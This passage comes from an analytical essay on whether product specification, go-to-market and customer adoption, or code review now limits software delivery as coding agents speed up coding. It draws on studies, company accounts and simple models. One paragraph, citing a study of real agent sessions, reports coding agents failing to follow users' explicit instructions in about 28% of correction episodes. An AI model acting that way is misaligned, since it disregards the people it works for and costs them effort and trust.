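Li and colleagues told their agents to ask clarifying questions and used newer models, which probably explains much of the difference. In an earlier experiment with 500 software issues, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that models didn't ask questions unless prompted. When made to ask, they did up to 74% better than when they worked from the shortened issue alone.

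*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value once an agent is 10% of the way through a long task, while clarifying inputs stays useful until about halfway. That favors settling the goal in writing before the agent starts.

Many gaps in a specification become visible only when someone starts the work, so a team may not be able to settle everything before then. Trinh and colleagues found that a model asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task.

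### One product manager and 68 requests

The product manager in *The Bottleneck Moved* saw no way to write a detailed specification for each of the 68 or so waiting requests. The account includes no time estimate, but at the 45 to 90 minutes per specification in Farrag's pilot, 68 would take roughly 51 to 102 hours. A product manager who can spare ten hours a week for writing would need five to ten weeks, and new requests would arrive in the meantime.

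If every request took about two hours to build, like the one in the account, the engineering would take 136 hours. A single engineer would need longer than the product manager, but five engineers could each finish in under a week and would spend most of the following weeks waiting for specifications. So whether specification is the bottleneck depends heavily on how many engineers each product manager writes specifications for, and on how large the features are. A day of specification adds little to the total time for a feature that takes three weeks to build.

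Many of the 68 requests presumably aren't worth building. The product manager doubts that writing specifications faster would solve the problem, and would rather write down the principles behind them so that engineers and agents can settle the details themselves.

### Letting agents write it, or skipping it

The arithmetic also assumes that a person writes the specifications. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, nearly all of whom supplied the intent, had agents draft the specification, and reviewed the result. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI is moving human effort from writing specifications to checking them. Farrag repeats a claim, not independently validated, that with Spec Kit, documents that used to take 12 hours need about 15 minutes of human steering. At that rate, all 68 would take 17 hours.

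Agents can also fill gaps in a specification by reading the existing code. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), a case study of one large change, the agent drafted a specification covering 110 files and then checked it against the code in 14 rounds of about 35 minutes. It made roughly 85 corrections and found 50 more files that the change would affect.

The code doesn't contain all the information needed to change it. Mastykarz (2026), in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, lists what a developer in a large organization has to know before adding a button, including which team owns the area, what security requirements apply and why nobody built it before. An agent might find the owner in the repository, but it probably won't find out there why nobody built the button.

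Agents are also still poor at judging a design. *SLR-Eval* (2026) gave 23 agents 58 design proposals from projects such as Linux and Kubernetes, and compared their criticisms and fixes with those of the projects' experts. The best agent scored 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6% of the experts' points were missed by every agent. These proposals are far harder than appointment reminders, and the scoring gave no credit for good criticisms that the experts hadn't made. Even so, agents did worst on scope and high-level design decisions, where a mistake in a specification can be expensive.

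A person therefore still has to read the draft, and often nobody reads it properly. Most of the practitioners who used specification tools, rather than made them, told Agarwal and colleagues that they read specifications only in part or left the review to other agents. The final specification in the 14-round case ran to 55 pages. If a draft that long omits the rate limit, a tired reader may well miss the omission too. Agents have made specifications easier to write, but the attention of people who know what was intended is still scarce.

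The other reply is to skip most of the specification, let the agent build something and correct it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions with coding agents in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* and noted that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer had to correct or push back against the agent. About 90% of these episodes took extra effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible damage.

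The study's breakdown of causes fits poorly with the specification view. About 12% of episodes involved an agent misreading an underspecified request, while about 28% involved an agent failing to follow an explicit instruction, which a better specification would not obviously have prevented. However, the study could only count problems that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat, so it would miss a problem like a missing rate limit, which nobody notices until the emails go out.

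Whether to specify or correct comes down to a simple comparison. Suppose a specification takes *w* hours to write and read, a mistake costs *c* hours, and the specification lowers the chance of that mistake by *q*. It pays for itself if

*q* × *c* > *w*.

If *w* is one hour, writing a specification to prevent a wrong label that takes 15 minutes to fix is never worthwhile, because *q* can't exceed 1. But a specification that lowers the chance of a flood of emails by only 3 percentage points is worth the hour if the flood would take 40 hours of repairs and apologies.

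The choices of practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study mostly fit this calculation. They write specifications for large new features and skip them for small fixes, one-off scripts and prototypes. One team reported that working from specifications took two to three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and about twice as long as direct prompting, and it couldn't prove that the code was any better. By the same reasoning, the twelve text replacements in *The Bottleneck Moved* might have been just as quick with a rough request and one round of corrections.

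## The view that messaging, selling and customer adoption are now the bottleneck

When a firm that sells to other organizations finishes a feature, its salespeople must learn to explain it, and its customers must approve it and start using it. Some people think finished work now piles up at these steps. *The AI Launch Gap*, by the software investor Mainsail Partners, argues that sales methods designed for slower releases can struggle to keep pace. *All the other bottlenecks*, a practitioner's blog post, compares unused features to stock filling a warehouse.

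### From release to use

Suppose the dental firm has finished its text-message reminders and wants to sell them to a chain of 40 clinics. Before any of the chain's patients gets a message, roughly the following has to happen:

1. The firm positions the feature, either as a reason to leave a rival's product or as an extra for clinics it already serves.
2. It sets a price. Each text costs the firm money, so a flat fee could lose money on a busy clinic, while charging per message means changing the billing system.
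3. A product marketer writes the messaging. Clinics care about empty appointment slots more than about texts, so the pitch starts there.
4. Someone writes the documentation, corrects the old help pages, and tells support staff what to do when a patient gets a reminder for the wrong day.
5. Salespeople learn to demonstrate the feature and answer objections, such as that older patients don't read texts.
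6. The chain approves the purchase. Patients' phone numbers will go to an outside texting company, so its security and privacy staff have questions.
7. The clinics roll the feature out. One tries it for a month, its receptionists learn to handle replies and stop phoning patients the day before, and then the other 39 follow.

chiefmartec's *More, faster!*, an essay in a newsletter on marketing technology, adds legal review and updates to the accounting system, the customer database and the AI agents that answer customers' questions. It argues that small features need less of this work but never none, and that the work grows with the size of the company. Some of the steps also have to wait for each other, since a salesperson can't quote a price that nobody has set.

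### Training 200 salespeople

Sales training is the easiest of these steps to quantify. If a firm has 200 salespeople and each needs two hours of training per launch, four launches a quarter require 4 × 200 × 2 = 1,600 hours of training. If coding agents allow the firm to launch 12 features a quarter, training takes 4,800 hours.

Each salesperson's training time rises only from 8 hours to 24, in a quarter of about 520 working hours. The extra 3,200 hours equal the working time of about six people, so the firm could make up for them by hiring 3% more salespeople. Training time alone would hardly make selling the bottleneck. Limits on memory and meeting time may matter more, since few people can remember 12 new pitches and a customer meeting lasts an hour however many features there are to show.

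The firm can also reduce the hours by covering several features in one session. If one of the two hours goes on things every session needs, such as practicing the pitch, and the other on the feature itself, a session covering three features takes four hours instead of the six needed for three separate sessions. The firm could also rank its launches by importance. For example, two of the 12 features could get the full two hours, four half an hour each, and six a note that takes five minutes to read.

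| Launches in a quarter | Hours per salesperson | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 features, separately | 8 | 1,600 |
| 12 features, separately | 24 | 4,800 |
| 12 features in four bundles of three | 16 | 3,200 |
| 12 features in one bundle | 13 | 2,600 |
| 12 features, ranked by importance | 6.5 | 1,300 |

Bundling makes customers wait. If engineers finish features at an even rate and the firm launches them once a quarter, the average feature waits six and a half weeks, which is longer than the 4.8 weeks the dental firm saved by coding five times faster. With four launches a quarter, the average wait is about a week and a half. Large firms do bundle features. For example, Salesforce (2026), which sells customer relationship software, releases major updates to its core products three times a year, with smaller ones in between.

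Ranking the features avoids the wait and takes fewer hours than the firm spent before it had agents, but only because the salespeople learn little about ten of the 12 features. That does no harm if those ten are small improvements that customers will come across anyway. If some of them are worth selling, the firm lacks the capacity to sell them, which would be a go-to-market bottleneck.

Rich Mironov expects messaging, selling and customer adoption to be a common bottleneck. In *10x Coding Speed Won't 10x Revenue* (2026), he uses made-up numbers to describe a firm that can build 100 products but promote only two or three big things a quarter, leaving 97 "sitting on the shelf".

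### Why customers absorb change slowly

A software firm can hire more marketers, but it can't add to the security staff its customers need to review new software. Mironov says that even before coding agents, a large customer adopting an improvement would review the technology, assess the effects on compliance and security, find a slot in its own infrastructure plans, and then do its own coding and testing. According to Mironov, this often took years, though that is a consultant's impression and not a measurement.

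These checks exist because a change that looks small to the vendor can break something the customer has connected to the product, or send data somewhere new. Retraining also costs the customer money. If each of the chain's 40 clinics has five receptionists who need an hour to learn the reminders, the chain pays for 200 hours of staff time on top of the price.

Customers' budget cycles add a delay that faster coding may not shorten. Suppose a customer decides each October what software to buy for the following year. Whether a feature is ready in March or May, the customer won't decide on it until October. Finishing two months earlier brings the purchase forward only if it lets the feature meet an October deadline it would otherwise have missed.

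For a customer like this, the gain from faster coding is small in percentage terms. If the chain takes a year to adopt the reminders, the whole process takes 68 weeks, including the 16 before launch. Coding five times faster cuts that to 63.2 weeks, a 7% reduction.

A customer that reviews features slowly can still adopt many of them, though, since the chain could have several under review at once. The limit is the number of changes its staff can handle at a time. Mironov didn't expect customers to try more than a few new features each quarter, and chiefmartec argues that customers have so little time and attention that releasing more and more becomes counterproductive. But even if each clinic tries only three features a quarter, offering 12 lets different clinics pick the three that suit them, so the other nine aren't all wasted.

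Buyers' demands may also be changing. In *Need for Speed in AI Sales*, Amble and da Costa (2025) describe the traditional steps in selling to a large organization as educating the market, running a pilot, proving a business case, negotiating security and procurement, and going live. After talking to sales leaders at AI companies, they report that buyers of AI products now expect faster deployment but also have stricter compliance requirements. They write for the venture capital firm a16z, so they have a stake in AI companies selling quickly.

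chiefmartec makes a subtler point, that customers can find it easier to take up a new product than to relearn one they already use. If so, slow absorption hurts established vendors more than start-ups. As evidence that customers absorb changes slowly, the essay mentions the poor uptake of AI features that vendors have added to existing products, but it gives no figures. Poor uptake is also ambiguous. Customers may be too busy to learn a useful feature, or they may have looked at it and decided it was no use, in which case the fault lies with product discovery. More sales training would help only with the busy ones.

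Mironov thinks the market also limits how many new products can succeed. If four in ten new products used to break even, and faster coding produces 100 products instead of ten, he expects only about four to succeed, because customers' software budgets won't grow tenfold. He allows that lower prices might raise the number to five or six. If he is right, the constraint is a shortage of demand, which in Goldratt's terms lies outside the firm, so hiring salespeople would do little for the industry as a whole. But Mironov assumes that the number of successes would stay nearly fixed and gives no evidence for it.

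### Who profits when products are easy to copy

If many similar products compete for the same budget, the firm that built one first may not profit from it. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of economist David Teece's 1986 paper on this problem, starts with the British company EMI, which invented the CAT scanner. EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973, lost its market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. *Appropriability and Firm Strategy* attributes General Electric's later success with scanners partly to its better marketing and sales channels.

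Teece's explanation has two main parts: how well an innovator can prevent copying, and who has the "complementary assets" a firm needs besides the invention, such as marketing, manufacturing and after-sales support. Coca-Cola can keep its formula secret, but a mathematical method is almost impossible to protect once people know it. If an invention is hard to copy, the inventor has time to build or buy complementary assets, but if it is easy to copy, profits tend to go to whoever already has them. Royal Crown was the first company to sell cola in a can and to sell diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately, and Royal Crown gained no significant advantage.

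Faster coding makes the visible parts of software easier to copy. Mironov expects competitors to use their own agents to reproduce a firm's features from its marketing materials. If a rival that already serves 5,000 clinics can copy the dental firm's reminders in two weeks, it can offer them to all 5,000 before the dental firm reaches its second chain. BCG's *Why B2B Software Firms Need a Go-to-Market Reset* reports that business buyers already face many lookalike AI products and want quick proof of value, though BCG is a consultancy that advises firms on go-to-market.

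This is a strong argument that distribution and service are valuable, but it doesn't show that they are the bottleneck. The larger rival could earn most of the profit through its salespeople even if they had plenty of time to spare.

Teece's framework is also somewhat encouraging for small firms that build quickly. He thought complementary assets mattered little in a young market, where firms are still competing to find the design that will become standard. An innovator is more likely to find that design if prototypes are cheap and the firm is close to its users. Trying many designs used to be too expensive in most industries, but coding agents have made it much cheaper in software. So distribution probably matters more for appointment software, where everybody knows roughly what the product does, than for kinds of AI product that buyers are still working out how to use.

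### What firms say about themselves

First-hand accounts from named firms mostly describe a different bottleneck. In an interview that Atlassian published, Maxime Prades, who leads product at the coding-agent company Cursor, said that engineers had always been the bottleneck at his former employer, Zendesk. "But now, at Cursor, I'm often the bottleneck," he said. Atlassian itself adds that a firm hasn't become fast if its decision-making, data, marketing and review haven't caught up.

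Jon Noronha, co-founder of the presentation software company Gamma, gave Atlassian a similar account. He said product managers hadn't sped up as much as engineers because they "deal with human constraints a lot more". At Gamma, a product manager and four engineers now do what he believes once took eight to ten engineers. He, too, named product managers as the constraint, not marketers or salespeople.

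These are anecdotes from interested parties. Cursor sells tools that make coding faster, and Atlassian, which has product partnerships with both companies, sells software for planning and coordinating work. The interviewees also work in product and were asked about product teams, so they might not notice if sales staff were falling behind.

Consultants who see more firms describe a similar shift. In McKinsey's *AI-powered software development*, Matt Linderman says that as clients coded faster, the bottleneck moved first to code review and then to product management. His colleague Janaki Palaniappan says people are still needed to explain a solution and persuade others to buy in, but she doesn't call this a bottleneck.

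The go-to-market view relies mostly on a marketing newsletter, a product consultant and an investor. They may well be right about firms that sell to large organizations, since Cursor and Gamma are young companies whose users can sign up without talking to a salesperson. But no source here gives a first-hand account of a firm that measured its backlog of finished features waiting for marketers.

### What selling costs

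Company accounts are better evidence, because firms have to report their spending consistently. The shares below come from dollar figures that Salesforce and Atlassian (2026) reported, and from NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026), which covers 309 software firms.

| | Sales and marketing, share of revenue | Research and development, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, year to January 2025 | 35.0% | 14.5% |
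| Salesforce, year to January 2026 | 34.5% | 14.4% |
| Atlassian, year to June 2025 | 21.8% | 51.2% |
| Atlassian, year to June 2026 | 23.4% | 49.7% |
| 309 US software firms, January 2026 data | 24.4%, including administration | 16.0% |

A large selling budget doesn't show that selling is the bottleneck. Salesforce spends more than twice as much on selling software as on developing it, but a firm can spend a third of its revenue on salespeople and still be limited by a lack of new products to sell.

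The trend is more useful, because firms would have good reason to move money into selling if faster coding had made it the constraint. Salesforce's share barely changed over the year. Figures in a later quarterly filing (Salesforce, 2026) work out at 33.9% for February to April 2026, down from 34.9% a year earlier.

The share of revenue Atlassian spends on marketing and sales appears to have risen, but its costs for the year include restructuring charges. In the final quarter, which had none, it spent 22.0% of revenue on marketing and sales, down from 22.7% in the same quarter of 2025. Neither company seems to be shifting its spending toward selling, although two companies are a small sample and budgets may take years to adjust.

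Another measure is what a firm spends to win a customer. KBCM's *2021 Private SaaS Company Survey* covered private companies that sell software by subscription. In 2020 the median company spent $1.67 on sales and marketing for each dollar of new yearly revenue from a new customer, but $0.63 for each extra dollar from an existing one. At those rates, the dental firm would spend $167,000 to win $100,000 of yearly revenue from new clinics, and $63,000 to get the same amount by selling reminders to clinics it already serves.

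More recent figures come only second-hand, from vendors' blogs. Digital Applied (2026) puts the median cost of a dollar of new recurring revenue at $2.00 in 2024. It also reports that a typical firm needed 18 months that year to earn back the cost of winning a customer, up from 14 a year earlier. According to SaaSHero's *B2B SaaS GTM Performance Metrics and Revenue Benchmarks*, which cites a survey of 146 companies, the payback time fell to 16 months in 2025. OnlyCFO's *2026 State of GTM* describes payback times at public software companies as fairly steady for several quarters, though well above their 2021 level.

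If these figures are roughly right, the cost of selling rose mainly before 2025, when coding agents were much weaker, and has since held steady or fallen slightly. That timing doesn't fit the view that faster coding created the bottleneck. But none of these figures measure features, so a firm could win customers at the usual cost while a growing share of what its engineers build goes unsold.

None of the sources above gives more direct evidence, such as the share of released features that salespeople pitch and customers use, or a survey asking product marketers and sales trainers how far behind they are. The central claim of the go-to-market view therefore remains untested.

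### Products that need no salesperson

Much of the work after release disappears if customers sign up on their own and the vendor updates the product continuously. The dental firm could turn on reminders for 5% of its smallest clinics, see whether they keep using them, and then extend them to the rest. It would need a short notice inside the product but no sales training. A clinic with one dentist also has no security department that would need to approve the feature.

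Companies seem to recover their selling costs sooner on cheaper products. In the survey cited by SaaSHero, the median payback time was 11 months for contracts worth under $5,000 a year and 22 months for those worth $50,000 to $100,000. Products that customers buy without a salesperson are presumably mostly in the cheaper group, although the survey figures don't separate them.

Atlassian built its business largely this way, selling for years through its website instead of a big sales force. It still spends a much smaller share of revenue on selling than Salesforce does. But it now wants more large customers, and its *Shareholder Letter Q4 FY26* (2026) mentions further investment in "enterprise sales". Self-service avoids the slow steps mainly by giving up the customers who insist on them, and those customers have a lot of money to spend.

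Selling to existing customers also skips some steps, because they have already approved the vendor. Emergence's *Introducing Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), an investor's report based on more than 560 companies, found that firms with $100 million in recurring revenue get 67% of their growth from existing customers. Such firms could earn more revenue by adding features, without spending proportionately more on finding new customers.

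Existing customers also have to put up with the changes. Continuous release spares a clinic the work of installing an update, but its receptionist still has to get used to a different screen. Mironov expects business customers to respond to faster releases by demanding more testing, quality guarantees, and penalties when something breaks. If they get those terms, a firm that releases daily will have to slow down for them or let them choose when to take each update, and some customers will again wait months for finished features.

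## The view that the bottleneck is still inside engineering

After an agent writes the code for a feature, engineers still have to review, test and release it before customers can use it. On this view, coding agents have moved the bottleneck within engineering, from writing code to reviewing it. The evidence is better here than for product work or selling, because software teams automatically keep a dated record of every code change, while few firms keep similar records of product decisions or sales pitches.

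### Whether coding has become faster

Engineering would still be the bottleneck if AI didn't speed up coding, and in 2025 the best evidence that it didn't came from METR. In its randomized trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

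That result is dated, because the trial ran from February to June 2025 and the tools have changed a great deal since. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included a small slowdown.

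The true speedup was probably larger. By then some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Becker and colleagues consider the data unreliable for this reason. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

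When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't have bothered with if it hadn't made them easy. Both figures may be too high, since developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points.

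In a November 2026 pilot, METR compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times from the newer model alone.

Coding has very probably become faster, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much. The argument that engineering is still the bottleneck now depends on what happens to code after it is written.

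### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the largest study of that question. It combines public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on AI use, covers more than 100,000 developers, and examines three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

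The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never did and who had been about as active exactly a year earlier. They went back a year because by 2025 many developers were using AI without leaving a public trace, so a comparison group from the same weeks might have included AI users. They tracked each pair's weekly output from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after. Their main estimates use weeks 21 to 30, since people tend to experiment heavily with a new tool at first.

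Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy stretch of work, which would make any tool look effective. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. GitHub Pro subscribers had a short burst of activity but no lasting gain. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at about 23% more commits, though Docker itself may have caused some of that gain. Adopters of interactive agents settled at 109% more, far more than this bias seems able to explain.

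| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | about +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none by definition | about +30% |

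The study's headline figures are 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases, cumulative across all three generations of tools. For interactive agents alone, the figures are 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor compare eight times as many lines with 30% more releases, but the first figure is for interactive agents alone and the second is for all three generations.

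Part of the gap between the 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases comes from how the study counts, because autonomous agents can add commits but can't publish releases. Without the agents, commits would still rise by about 140%, and releases by the same 30%.

The percentages also exaggerate how much more code a firm would get, because they average each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, though together they produce only 11% more. The most active quarter of developers, who had averaged between 20 and 25 commits a week depending on the tool, gained 21% from autocomplete, 62% from interactive agents and 7% from autonomous ones. That adds up to about 90%, which is probably a better estimate for full-time engineers. The falloff between coding and releasing appears among both active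 and less active developers.

The release figures are the least certain. They cover only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, about 2,800 of the 17,000 Claude Code adopters. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, but the estimates for Copilot's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

### The layered model

To explain the falloff, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of layers, from lines of code up to releases. Each layer combines the output of the layer below with new effort, such as reviewing code or coordinating with colleagues. When the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is below one, extra code is of limited use without extra effort to review and combine it.

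Suppose AI multiplies the output of one layer by *A* while the human effort in the next layer stays the same. The next layer's output is then multiplied by

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a layer depends on the one below. When θ is 0.75, a 1% increase in what a layer receives from the one below raises its output by about 0.75%.

The researchers fit θ and σ to the results for autocomplete, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −0.75/0.25 = −3.

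Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so *A* is 3.28. Then *A*^−3 is about 0.028, and the formula gives

(0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54,

or 54% more files. Putting 1.54 back in as the new *A* gives the prediction for commits, and so on up to releases.

| Layer | Predicted gain | Gain found |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
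| Releases | 9% | 10% |

If the supply of code were unlimited, *A*^−3 would shrink to zero, leaving 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so the next layer's output would rise by at most 59%. After all five steps, releases would rise by about 9.4%, compared with the 9.1% rise the model gives for autocomplete's actual gain in lines. According to the model, autocomplete had already delivered almost all the extra releases that faster typing could provide.

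Interactive agents did much better than that. If they had only helped developers write lines of code, the model would predict 58% more files and about 9% more releases. The researchers found increases of 187% and 20%. They conclude that these agents also help at later layers, for example by editing several files at once or summarizing a change for its reviewer.

The close fit for autocomplete is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers could adjust two numbers to match only five results. They also assumed that θ and σ are the same at every layer, and that people don't move their effort to where it is scarce. They call the model highly stylized and treat its values as suggestive.

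### What the GitHub records can't show

The study's chain begins at lines of code, so it doesn't measure product discovery. The scarce effort in its model could be review or testing, but it could also be deciding whether to release a feature. If a finished feature waits two weeks while a product manager considers whether customers want it, releases fall behind commits just as they would if the feature were waiting for review.

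A skeptical blog review, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, makes a similar point by applying Amdahl's law to the study's figures. The reviewer finds that, for all three generations of tools, releases grew as if AI had sped up only about 35% of the work, and attributes the other 65% to finding and defining tasks, planning, meetings and reaching agreement. Some of that 65% is product work, so the same data could support Ng's view almost as well as the view that engineering is the bottleneck.

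Releases are also an awkward measure of output. A team that publishes a new version every month can triple the number of features in each one without releasing more often. In that case, the falloff would partly reflect fixed release schedules. And the data come from public projects, many of which have no product managers or salespeople. Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps appeared in app stores, but total use of them didn't rise. Their study doesn't cover software made for businesses or for a company's own use.

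### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fills part of that gap with a study of a single firm, a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

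The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times the original level as use accumulated. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so AI may or may not have caused it.

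The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company was also close to a best case, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. So coding itself may still be slow at a firm whose product is one large, old program.

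Developers don't seem to have gamed the public target by splitting their changes into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

It also struggled to review everything. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

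| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

A person approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, both before and after. Pull requests the company labeled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is good evidence that review became a constraint. The company kept increasing its output mostly by bypassing its human reviewers.

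So far, the lighter review hasn't caused visible damage. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. But He and colleagues could not observe failures in use or how hard the code will be to maintain, and those problems may take years to show up.

The study also has some bearing on the product view. Heavier AI use was associated with about twice as many new-feature pull requests per developer, so these engineers evidently didn't run out of things to build. The data end when the code is merged, so they don't show whether customers wanted the features.

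### Review time and failed releases

Farrag reports tracking data on more than 10,000 developers in which a 98% increase in merged pull requests accompanied a 91% increase in review time, and organizations' overall delivery did not improve. The figures appear to come from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams and so benefits when managers worry about hidden delays. The data also show only a correlation, and teams that used AI heavily may have differed in other ways.

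Their meaning depends on what "review time" covers. If it is the time reviewers spend working on each pull request, the dental firm could review only about eight features a quarter instead of 15, no more than it could code before it had agents. Review would be its bottleneck, and the agents would not have increased its output. But if pull requests mostly spend the extra time waiting for a reviewer, the figure measures delay rather than how many pull requests the reviewers could handle.

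Google's DORA research program surveys people who build software. According to Farrag, its 2024 report associated a 25% increase in AI adoption with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, which is roughly how reliably a team releases changes without breaking anything. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports that DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people linked AI adoption to higher throughput but still to lower stability.

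One would expect lower stability if testing hadn't kept up with coding. But the teams in the 2025 survey were also delivering more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that review and testing hold back output. Some of them may have gotten past that constraint by checking less, like the company with the doubling target. DORA's results are also correlations, so they can't show whether AI caused the failures.

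### How faster tasks can lengthen a queue

AI can reduce the average time a task takes and still lengthen the queue of waiting tasks. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows how, using a mathematical model in which tasks arrive at random and wait for a team's attention.

In their example, a task done by hand takes about an hour, with little variation. With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing a draft. In 15% of cases, the reviewer misses an error that later takes an average of about 2 hours 20 minutes to fix. The average human time per task is then 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33, or 0.85 hours, 15% less than by hand.

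If *λ* tasks arrive per hour and the team can supply one hour of attention per hour, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before anyone starts on a task as

*W* = *λ* × E[*T*²] / (2 × (1 − *λ* × E[*T*])).

*T* is the human time a task takes, including repairs, and E means the average. Because the formula squares *T* before averaging, a few very long tasks add a lot to the wait. E[*T*²] is 1.10 by hand but 1.63 with AI, even though AI shortens the average task.

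| Tasks per hour | Wait by hand | Wait with AI | Wait plus work, by hand | Wait plus work, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 hours | 0.71 hours | 1.55 hours | 1.56 hours |
| 0.9 | 4.95 hours | 3.11 hours | 5.95 hours | 3.96 hours |

With these numbers, AI lengthens the wait whenever fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. Above that rate, a team working by hand is so busy that saving 15% of its time outweighs the occasional long repair. But the harm is small. At 0.5 tasks per hour, a task waits nearly ten minutes longer with AI, but the work is quicker by almost as much, so the total time is about the same. The effect would be worse if repairs were rarer but longer.

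The comparison also assumes that AI doesn't change how many tasks arrive, but coding agents usually lead to more pull requests. If AI doubled the arrival rate in this example from 0.5 to 1 task per hour, the average wait would rise from 0.71 to about 5.4 hours. For software teams, the increase in arrivals is probably a bigger danger than the variation that Bartolucci and Vivo focus on.

Bartolucci and Vivo's model also helps explain the silent approvals at the company with the doubling target. Reviewing one draft delays every draft behind it, so as the queue grows, it makes sense for reviewers to let riskier drafts through unchecked. They get this result without assuming that anyone is lazy or careless, but they don't test the model on data from real teams.

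### Whether agents will take over review and testing

This limit may be temporary, because agents are also learning to review and test code. Demirer and colleagues accept that the gap between writing and shipping may narrow. Autocomplete helped only with lines of code, while newer agents also help with commits and pull requests, which have fewer human steps left before release.

Large firms have been automating these steps for some time. Bhati describes a Google system that proposes edits to resolve reviewers' comments. Developers at Google spend an average of about 60 minutes on each change between sending it for review and submitting it. Meta built a system that writes tests and discards the useless ones. In one evaluation, 57% of the tests it generated passed reliably and 25% checked code that no earlier test had covered. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests it recommended.

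At the company with the doubling target, AI was already reviewing more pull requests than people were. If the company's bug rates stay flat for another few years, that would be strong evidence that much human review was unnecessary.

The main objection to AI review is that the reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. If both misread a rule about when patients may receive messages, neither will report a problem. More automated tests don't necessarily help either. Bhati cites a study in which agents wrote tests about equally often whether or not they solved the task. Bhati suggests that people review only the risky changes and leave the rest to automatic checks. This seems sensible, although someone still has to recognize which changes are risky.

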